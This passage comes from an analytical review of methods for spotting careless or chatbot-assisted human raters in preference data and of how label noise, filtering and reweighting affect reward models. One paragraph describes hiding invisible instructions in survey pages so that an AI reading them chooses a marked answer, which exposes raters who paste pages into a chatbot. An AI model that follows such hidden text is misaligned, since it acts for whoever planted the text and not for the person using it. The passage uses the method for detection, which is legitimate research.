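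The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five good tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been people who looked up answers or pasted them in. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own staff reported that the platform's checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

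These results are about agents that mostly work alone. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to help them answer, which Sehgal and colleagues consider the more likely threat.

The tests also transfer poorly to preference labels. The most effective one looked for unnatural typing, but a rater who clicks one of two buttons doesn't type. Hidden text might work better. The researchers put instructions in transparent letters, which a person can't see but an AI can read. In a few comparisons, a developer could hide an instruction to choose the plainly worse response. A rater who copied the whole page into a chatbot might be caught, but one who sent a screenshot would not.

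### Careful raters without a firm answer

Attentive raters can fail consistency tests because the responses they compare are about equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose "about the same" in 148 of the 821 retained judgments (18%), even though the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. Suppose an attentive rater had only two buttons, so she chose at random on 18% of comparisons and answered consistently on the rest. She would agree with herself on 91% of repeats on average, so she would usually fail a test that requires 95 matches in 100.

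Other judgments depend on what comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever are salient at that moment. With the wedding prompt, a rater might think of honesty one day and of the friend's feelings the next. Suppose 73% of the considerations she could think of favor the honest advice. Each time, she thinks of a few at random and sides with the majority:

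| Considerations she thinks of | Chance of choosing the honest advice | Agreement on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 87% | 78% |

A rater who reads every word but thinks of only one consideration will often contradict herself. If she thinks for longer, she becomes more consistent. Extra effort can therefore reduce the instability δ as well as raise the attention rate η, which makes the two harder to distinguish. If a warning made this rater think harder, her test-retest agreement would rise, and the developer might wrongly conclude that she had been guessing before.

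### Whether inattention explains the inconsistencies

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four kinds, according to how much information they carry about the rater's values:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Information | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the form requires an answer | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever is salient | Weak | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
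| Measurement artifact | A failure of the process, such as confusion about the task or careless reading | None | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Real values or tastes, though perhaps not fully settled | Strongest | Use it for training |

This scheme classifies careless reading as a measurement artifact. The researchers put only 4 of their 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in that category, but their coding rules define it narrowly. A case typically counts as an artifact if the response was clearly bad and the rater still gave it a moderate or high score. A rater who carelessly gave a low score to a good greeting would instead be coded as having a non-attitude. The four cases are therefore a poor guide to how common inattention was.

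Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 involved pleasantries and 7 involved questions of fact. None involved values, where the researchers think invalid answers matter most.

Non-attitudes also seem to overlap with inattention in the PluriHarms data. In 31 of 392 cases (8%), a rater scored the prompt that the researchers judged more harmful at least 15 points below its milder counterpart. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes and suggest that the rater was not "meaningfully engaging with the content", which is hard to distinguish from not paying attention.

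Their main reply to the inattention objection is that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures comparing raters who passed with raters who failed. The fact that inconsistencies vary with content doesn't rule out inattention either, because attention can also vary with content. People may skim a greeting because it is dull or a paragraph about reactors because it is hard.

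They also argue that inconsistency is typical of raters. The median PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of similar pairs. That is surprisingly high, since the same paper reports a rate of 20% among its 683 candidate pairs. The 56% appears to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. That pool seems likely to include different responses to the same prompt, in which case many of the gaps may exist only because the rater liked one response better.

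A further argument is that the traits of raters predict very little. For each PluriHarms rater a and each theme t, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}$$

The ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. Age, education, politics, psychological factors and other traits explained almost none of the differences in this ratio. This makes it hard to screen raters by background, but it doesn't count against inattention as an explanation, because none of the traits measured effort. The ratio is also a strange measure of consistency, because prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who notices those differences may get a higher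 ratio than one who gives all the prompts on that theme a 90.

Other studies give better evidence that careful people give unstable answers. Roberts and colleagues, in their gambling experiment, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in their vehicle experiment, excluded people who failed attention checks, and presentation still changed the choices of those who remained. Ghafouri and colleagues are therefore probably right that inattention doesn't explain all inconsistency, though their own data don't show how much it does explain.

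### What passing a golden question shows

The reply about attention checks also depends on how strongly passing one indicates that a rater was paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 90 Prolific workers each chose the safer response in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, and workers who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay.

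For 45 workers, the checks were golden questions for which a reward model put the probability of the right answer above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response. The researchers then measured accuracy on the seven comparisons that weren't checks:

| Type of check | Accuracy of workers who passed both | Accuracy of workers who failed at least one | Gap |
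|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions chosen with a reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that golden questions are better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, because a rater can spot an explicit instruction and skim everything else. But the two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, and with 45 workers in each group and seven comparisons per worker, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points.

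A careful rater can also fail a check that uses an explicit instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to select the safer response, but the added line was an instruction to select a response explaining how to make an ex feel bad on social media. A worker who noticed the conflict and stuck to the task would have failed the check.

Two questions are also too few to judge one rater reliably. A rater who guesses every time has a 25% chance of passing both, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons has an 81% chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions.

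Adding questions helps less than one might expect, because raters can respond to the test. If a rater's effort never changed, the risk of misjudging her would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. But a rater who expects to pass comfortably can ease off until she is only just above the cutoff. To keep her at the level of effort it wants, the developer has to set the cutoff close to that level, and then luck has more influence on whether she passes. The researchers prove that the variance of the result shrinks only at a rate of

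$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

At that rate, going from 25 to 100 golden questions reduces the variance by a little under 60%.

The workers who passed the golden questions still got 7.8% of the other comparisons wrong, although these also had relatively clear answers. If those errors were independent lapses, the same workers would contradict themselves on about 14% of repeats (2 × 0.078 × 0.922). Ordinary lapses could produce a fair amount of inconsistency among raters who pass attention checks, which weakens the reply by Ghafouri and colleagues. Some of the errors may have been honest disagreements, since in one comparison both responses gave advice on publicly shaming a political opponent. Because all nine comparisons were meant to have clear answers, the experiment doesn't show whether golden questions predict care on close comparisons.

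### Response times and agreement with other raters

The researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues named unusually fast completion as one of their most common signs of AI use, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast labels. A very short time is good evidence that a rater didn't read everything. Most people need more than two minutes to read two 300-word responses, so a rater who labels them after 15 seconds can't have read both in full. The label may still be right, because a careful rater can stop once she sees that one response is in the wrong language.

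A long response time is weaker evidence of care. The rater may have left the page open or been waiting for a chatbot. In the Prolific records, longer submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, although longer studies also give people more chances to use it. Speed was also a poor guide among the Setswana students, who sped up most while their agreement was stable.

It might be more informative to check whether a rater spends more time on longer responses. Times should increase with length for a rater who reads both responses, but not for one who guesses or only checks which is longer. A rater who knew about the check could defeat it by waiting longer on longer responses.

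Comparing a rater with other people has a different weakness, because it can penalize careful raters for having unusual preferences. Suppose 73% of careful people prefer the honest wedding advice, and each of them would make the same choice every time. A careful rater who prefers the white lie will agree with another careful person only 27% of the time on that comparison, while a guesser will agree 50% of the time. If she weighs kindness more heavily than most people, her agreement will be low on many prompts. A developer who removed the raters with the lowest agreement could remove her before the guesser.

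Agreement scores may also favor raters who use chatbots. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers each labeled 20 texts, using tasks from published papers. The workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, whether ambiguity was measured by disagreement among AI models or among people. AI models' agreement with human coders closely tracked the coders' agreement with one another, but the crowd workers consistently agreed less with the coders. If preference labels behave similarly, a rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts could score higher than one who does her own work.

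### Whether a score describes the person or the session

A developer who dismisses a rater for low consistency is assuming that her score would stay low. Suppose her test-retest agreement in a session depends on a lasting personal level, a temporary deviation and luck. If each session contains n repeats, the correlation between raters' scores in two sessions is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_s^2+p(1-p)/n}$$

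Here σ_p² is the variance between people's lasting levels, σ_s² is the variance between one person's sessions, and p is the average agreement. The last term in the denominator is the variance due to chance.

Luck can account for most of the variation in raters' scores. Among the 16 crowdworkers tested by Abercrombie and colleagues, it explains about half of the variance in self-agreement, and the real differences between workers have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Even if those differences were permanent, the correlation between two scores from the same workers would be about 0.48 with 200 repeats, 0.32 with 100 and only 0.08 with 20. In a group that included some outright guessers, the real differences would be larger and the scores more reliable.

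Scores can also change because people change over time. The Setswana students agreed with each other much less by the end of their project. Scores of economic rationality, which measure how well someone's choices fit consistent preferences, can instead improve. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* found that far fewer participants broke the contraction rule in their last decisions than in the first round, so a first-round score would have described many of them poorly later on.

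Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not a stable trait that a developer could predict. In their model of the PluriHarms ratios, differences between raters account for about 11% of the unexplained variance, differences between themes for 51%, and everything else for 37%. But the 11% may still matter, because each rater has ratios for about 23 themes, and averaging over them would remove much of the remaining noise, though less than usual because one prompt can belong to several themes. The larger problem is that no rater scored the same prompts on a second occasion, so the data can't show whether the same people would be inconsistent again.

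AI use looks more like a personal habit, because a few workers accounted for most of it over more than three years. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend combining warning signs about each worker across studies. However, they identified the heaviest users in hindsight, and a platform would have to identify them in advance.

A developer could test whether a consistency score reflects the rater or the session by splitting each session's repeated comparisons into two random halves. If raters' scores on the two halves are strongly correlated but their scores from different weeks aren't, the score reflects the session. The developer would then have more reason to discard a bad batch than to dismiss the rater.

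### Which tests catch which raters

The table assumes that the developer shuffles the sides, uses enough comparisons to limit the role of luck, and has golden questions with clear answers. Most entries follow from the reasoning above and have not been tested directly on preference labels.

| Rater | Reads with care? | Repeats, same sides | Repeats, sides swapped | Cycles | Golden questions | Very short times | Agreement with others |
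|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | No | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Often flagged | Flagged |
| Always clicks left | No | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Often flagged | Flagged |
| Always picks the longer response | No | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flagged if the shorter one is often right | Often flagged | Depends on others' taste for length |
| Judges by the openings alone | No | Usually passes | Usually passes | Usually passes | Flagged if the flaws come late | Often flagged | Depends on how often the better opening wins |
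| Copies a chatbot's verdict | No | Usually passes | Flagged if the chatbot favors a position | Usually passes | Usually passes | May pass | Usually passes |
| Applies a different standard | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flagged if the answer depends on the standard | Passes | Often flagged |
| Has no preference on many pairs | Yes | Often flagged | Often flagged | Sometimes flagged | Passes | Passes | Sometimes flagged |
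| Forms judgments on the spot | Yes | Often flagged | Often flagged | Sometimes flagged | Usually passes | Passes | Sometimes flagged |
| Weighs several qualities by a steady rule | Yes | Passes | Passes | Sometimes flagged | Passes | Passes | Depends on how others weigh them |

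## What discarding or down-weighting flagged raters does to a reward model

Removing flagged raters' labels is worthwhile only if it does more good than harm, and random guesses do less damage than one might expect.

### How guessing shrinks the gaps

In the coin-flip model of Liu and colleagues, if careful raters pick the better response with probability p and a share λ of all labels are guesses, the share of labels that go to the better response is

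$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With p at 0.9 and λ at 0.2, this comes to 0.82. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two reward scores is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

Wide gaps shrink the most. With the same 20% of labels guessed, a gap of 0.41 (p = 0.6) falls to 0.32, while a gap of 4.60 (p = 0.99) falls to 2.11. No response can win more than 90% of the labels, so no gap can exceed 2.20.

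Guessing doesn't change which of two responses wins, because p_obs is above one half whenever p is. With three or more responses, guessing can change the ranking if raters guess more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose careful raters prefer x to y 55% of the time, y to z 95% of the time, and x to z 96% of the time. If raters read the first two pairs but guess whenever they see x with z, x wins 55% of its comparisons with y and 50% with z, while y wins 45% of its comparisons with x and 95% with z. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by total wins, so it puts y above x.

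Labels that follow a frame can reverse even a single pair. If a share φ of labels always goes to the worse response, perhaps because it has more headings, the better response wins only (1 − φ)p of the labels. It loses its majority when

$$\varphi > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For the wedding prompt, where 73% of careful raters prefer the honest advice, the threshold is about 32%. For a close pair with p = 0.55, it is 9%. A developer who knows λ can correct for guessing by solving the first formula for p. Correcting for a frame also requires knowing which response the frame favors.

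### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu measured the damage by randomly flipping labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, and training two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On clear pairs, a flipped label is wrong. Half of random guesses contradict the label that a careful reading would have produced, so flipping 10% of labels is equivalent to guessing on 20%.

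| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of guesses | Loss of accuracy, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy here is the share of 8,552 test pairs on which the reward model scores the original rater's choice higher. Flipping 10% of labels changed which response the model scored higher on 11% of test pairs, but most of these changes canceled out in the accuracy figure, because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

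The reward margin, the average difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses, fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halved at 16.3% flips in the smaller model and 32.6% in the larger one, equivalent to random guesses on about 33% and 65% of comparisons. Wu warns that a developer who checks only accuracy would miss this. But flips are expected to shrink the margin while barely changing accuracy, and a smaller margin does little harm where only the order of the scores matters. The larger model kept more of its margin than the formula predicts, since 32.6% flips should shrink even narrow gaps to about 35% of their size rather than half. This may be because its scores were overconfident.

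These flips also came on top of errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%.

It also mattered which labels were flipped. Wu, whose other experiment found that raters seldom notice a swapped choice, expects unstable labels to cluster on close pairs. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%, and flipping a random 30% changed 20%. This is surprising, because a flipped label is further from the truth on a clear pair than on a close one. Wu suggests that much of what the model learns comes from close pairs. However, flipping every close pair is a poor imitation of guessing. It teaches the model the opposite rule, as a shared bias would, whereas a rater who guesses on close pairs reverses only about half of those labels,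 which leaves nothing to learn from them.

Wu also tested best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. With up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, a reward model trained on unflipped labels improved the selected response by 0.335 points, as scored by the clean reward model. A reward model trained with half the labels flipped produced about zero improvement, although its own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. The test favored the clean model because the judge had learned from the same labels.

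### What filtering changed in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues show that removing inconsistent raters can change a dataset's aggregate ratings. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of the inconsistency ratio, which measures how widely a rater's scores vary within a theme. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

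The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they list 17 prompts whose verdict flipped when the panel came only from the consistent half of raters, and 11 whose verdict flipped when it came only from the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

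Either figure shows that filtering changes verdicts, but not that it improves the labels. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, and splitting the raters by any trait related to strictness would also flip some verdicts. Comparing panels drawn from random halves of the raters would show how many verdicts flip by chance.

A high ratio may reflect leniency rather than inconsistency. Suppose four prompts on one theme become steadily more harmful. A strict rater scores them 85, 95, 100 and 100, and a lenient rater scores them 10, 40, 70 and 95. Both rank the prompts in order of harm, but the strict rater's scores are bunched near the top of the scale. If she gives low scores to harmless prompts on other themes, her overall spread is wide and her ratio is low. Removing raters with high ratios would make the remaining ratings stricter but no more careful.

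Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels by their measures would improve a reward model. To find out, a developer could train one reward model on all the labels and another on the labels left after filtering, then test both on comparisons that experts have checked.

### When removing raters helps

Suppose 100 raters each give one label, 80 of them are careful, 20 always guess, and the responses are close in quality. The guesses shrink the better response's average lead by a fifth but leave the random variation in the labels almost unchanged. The 100 labels are therefore about as informative as 64 careful ones (0.8² × 100). Removing all 20 guessers leaves 80 careful labels, which carry about 25% more information than the original 100.

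That advantage disappears if the test also flags 16 of the careful raters, because only 64 remain. Even if a test catches every guesser, discarding the flagged raters has no benefit once the share of careful raters it wrongly flags equals the share of raters who guess. If 5% of raters guess, wrongly flagging 5% of the others cancels the benefit. In the earlier example of a repeat test with 100 comparisons, an instability of 0.1 caused 74% of raters with the target level of attention to fail.

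Deletion is even worse when raters guess only part of the time. If half the raters are always careful and the other half guess on 40% of comparisons, the 100 labels are again worth 64 careful ones. Deleting the less careful half leaves 50. Weighting each label by its rater's attention rate raises the value to 68, a 6% gain, but only if the developer knows those rates. Estimates from a few dozen repeated comparisons could easily be too noisy to achieve that gain.

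The treatments also push the reward scores in different directions. Take the earlier example in which 40 of 100 people guess on the wedding pair and the other 60 prefer B, the honest advice, to A, the white lie, by 73% to 27%:

| Treatment | Labels left | Share for B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 64% | 0.57 |
| Give the guessers' labels half weight | 100 | 67% | 0.72 |
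| Delete the guessers | 60 | 73% | 1.00 |
| Replace the guessers with careful raters | 100 | 73% | 1.00 |
| Delete the guessers and half the careful raters who prefer A | 52 | 84% | 1.69 |
| Delete every label for A | 64 | 100% | No limit |

A developer who removed raters for disagreeing with others could end up with the 84%. Deleting every label for A is more extreme. It removes 16 careful judgments along with 20 guesses, but keeps the 20 guesses that happened to be for B.

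### Deleting labels without knowing the raters

Most published methods clean individual labels because public datasets often don't identify raters. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automated methods on four datasets, some with labels from AI models. They trained a small Llama 3 model directly on the cleaned labels and used a separate reward model to score its responses.

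The method with the best scores used a committee of six public reward models. It treated a label as unreliable when more than half of them preferred the rejected response. Yeh and Li then either deleted or flipped those labels:

| Dataset | Average score, no cleaning | Labels deleted | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
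| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping the flagged labels did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. When Yeh and Li examined 50 of the flagged comparisons in HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

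The gains from deletion may have little to do with careless raters. Another method, which ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, also beat no cleaning on three of the datasets. The scoring also favors the committee. If reward models tend to prefer the same responses, deleting the labels they disagree with should raise the score from another reward model, even where the raters were right. GPT-4o, the second judge, rated the committee-cleaned model as good as or better than the original on 65% to 77% of prompts, but that figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good models would also score above 50%.

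Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but on UltraFeedback, one of the two methods whose removal rate they varied lowered the average score at every rate from 10% to 40%. They also acknowledge that they can't measure how many good labels each method throws away.

### Weighting raters and labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses rater identities. Its method starts with several people's labels for each comparison. It alternates between inferring the likely true preference on each comparison, with more weight on reliable raters' labels, and re-estimating each rater's reliability from how often their labels match the inferred preferences. It drops comparisons it infers to be ties and gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree.

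They tested it on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters. The results below are for a small Llama 3 model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary combined labels | 43.7% |
| Ordinary labels with weights | 42.5% |
| Ordinary labels without the least confident ones | 45.2% |
| Inferred labels without weights | 45.4% |
| Inferred labels with weights | 46.6% |

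Weighting alone didn't help, and most of the improvement came from the inferred labels. Much of that gain may come from leaving out unclear comparisons, because the share classified as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Dropping the comparisons on which raters reported the least confidence did almost as well. The full method lowered the Arena-Hard result for a Qwen model from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The method assumes one underlying preference per comparison, so a careful rater who often prefers the kinder answer can look unreliable. Raters with few labels also received unstable scores. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each label's position in the list as if it were a rater. The Llama model's win rate still rose from 35.0% to 36.7%, so some of the benefit may not depend on knowing who the raters are.

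The effect of a weight also depends on how it is used in training. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each label's training penalty by a measure of the label's reliability. This reduces a bad rater's influence relative to others, but it can't undo the shrinkage that guessing causes. If 20% of everyone's labels are guesses and every label gets a weight of 0.8, the better response still gets 82% of the total weight.

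*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead puts the weight inside the probability of the label. If w is the chance that a label transmits the true preference instead of its opposite, then

$$P(\text{label for the better response}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 means the label is faithful, 1/2 means it is uninformative, and 0 means it is reversed. In the guessing model, w equals 1 − λ/2, so 20% of guesses gives a weight of 0.9. With that weight, an observed share of 0.82 recovers the original p of 0.9. But w is hard to estimate. A separate weight for every comparison could explain any label, so the method penalizes departures from full reliability and relies on most comparisons being reliable.

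Learned weights become less useful as the share of wrong labels grows. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), a network learned to weight labels without information about the raters. Its weights for flipped and unflipped labels differed clearly when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped. The two sets of weights were very similar when 40% were flipped on HH-RLHF, which is the error rate expected if raters guessed on 80% of comparisons.

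None of these methods involves judging a comparison again. Replacing a suspect label with a new one of the same average quality adds no more correct labels than deleting it and buying a label for a new prompt, but it keeps the disputed comparison in the dataset. That matters if the disputes concern values, because deleting those comparisons would leave the reward model with mostly easy cases. Relabeling is also more attractive if the second rater is more careful or has more time.

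### The dispute over "irrational" respondents

Health economists have argued for two decades about deleting flagged respondents. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical options, such as two treatments that differ in cost and effectiveness, and researchers estimate how much each feature matters. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) examines the two most common checks. One repeats a choice, and the other includes an option that is at least as good as its rival in every respect.

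Some researchers exclude everyone who fails a check. *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults* excluded the 19.8% of its sample who chose the worse of two walking programs in a single check, which left 802 people. If everyone who failed was guessing, about as many guessers would have passed by luck, and they would make up about a quarter of the remaining sample.

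Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue that deleting responses may remove valid preferences, make the sample less representative and reduce statistical power. They add that random utility theory, which includes the Bradley–Terry model and allows for a random element in each choice, may be able to handle such responses.

Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, had people think aloud as they chose. Rationality tests classified some people as irrational although their reasoning made sense. For example, some assumed that a more expensive medical test was better, which gave them a reason to pick an option that looked worse as described. A rater might likewise prefer a response with no sources because she suspects that the other response's sources are invented.

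Other failures do look careless. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people in a health survey chose the plainly worse option, and one of them picked the more expensive program because it "costs less". The paper distinguishes random errors, which don't require deletion, from systematic errors, which tend to bias the results. The calculations for guessing and framing support that distinction.

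In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, 77% of the 161 respondents gave the same answer to a repeated choice. Excluding the rest reduced statistical power but left the relative sizes of the estimates unchanged, as one would expect if the errors were mostly random. The researchers kept all respondents in their analysis.

Deletion could matter more when failures reflect strong opinions. Healthcare Economist's *respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) warns that deletion may remove the people who most strongly favor one type of treatment. The choice of test also affects who is at risk of being removed. Johnson, Yang and Reed, in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, found that tests of whether people repeat their answers had the highest failure rate. Only three of the datasets they summarized included a test for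 cycles, and nobody failed it.

*Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* (MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still no standard for how many failures make a person's data unacceptable. It recommends treating a failure as an unexpected response that calls for further inquiry. It also suggests latent class models, which group people by their patterns of choice. A developer could use one to estimate the probability that each rater belongs to a group that guesses, and weight that rater's labels accordingly. But a group that always picks the longer response would be as hard to interpret as a single rater who does.
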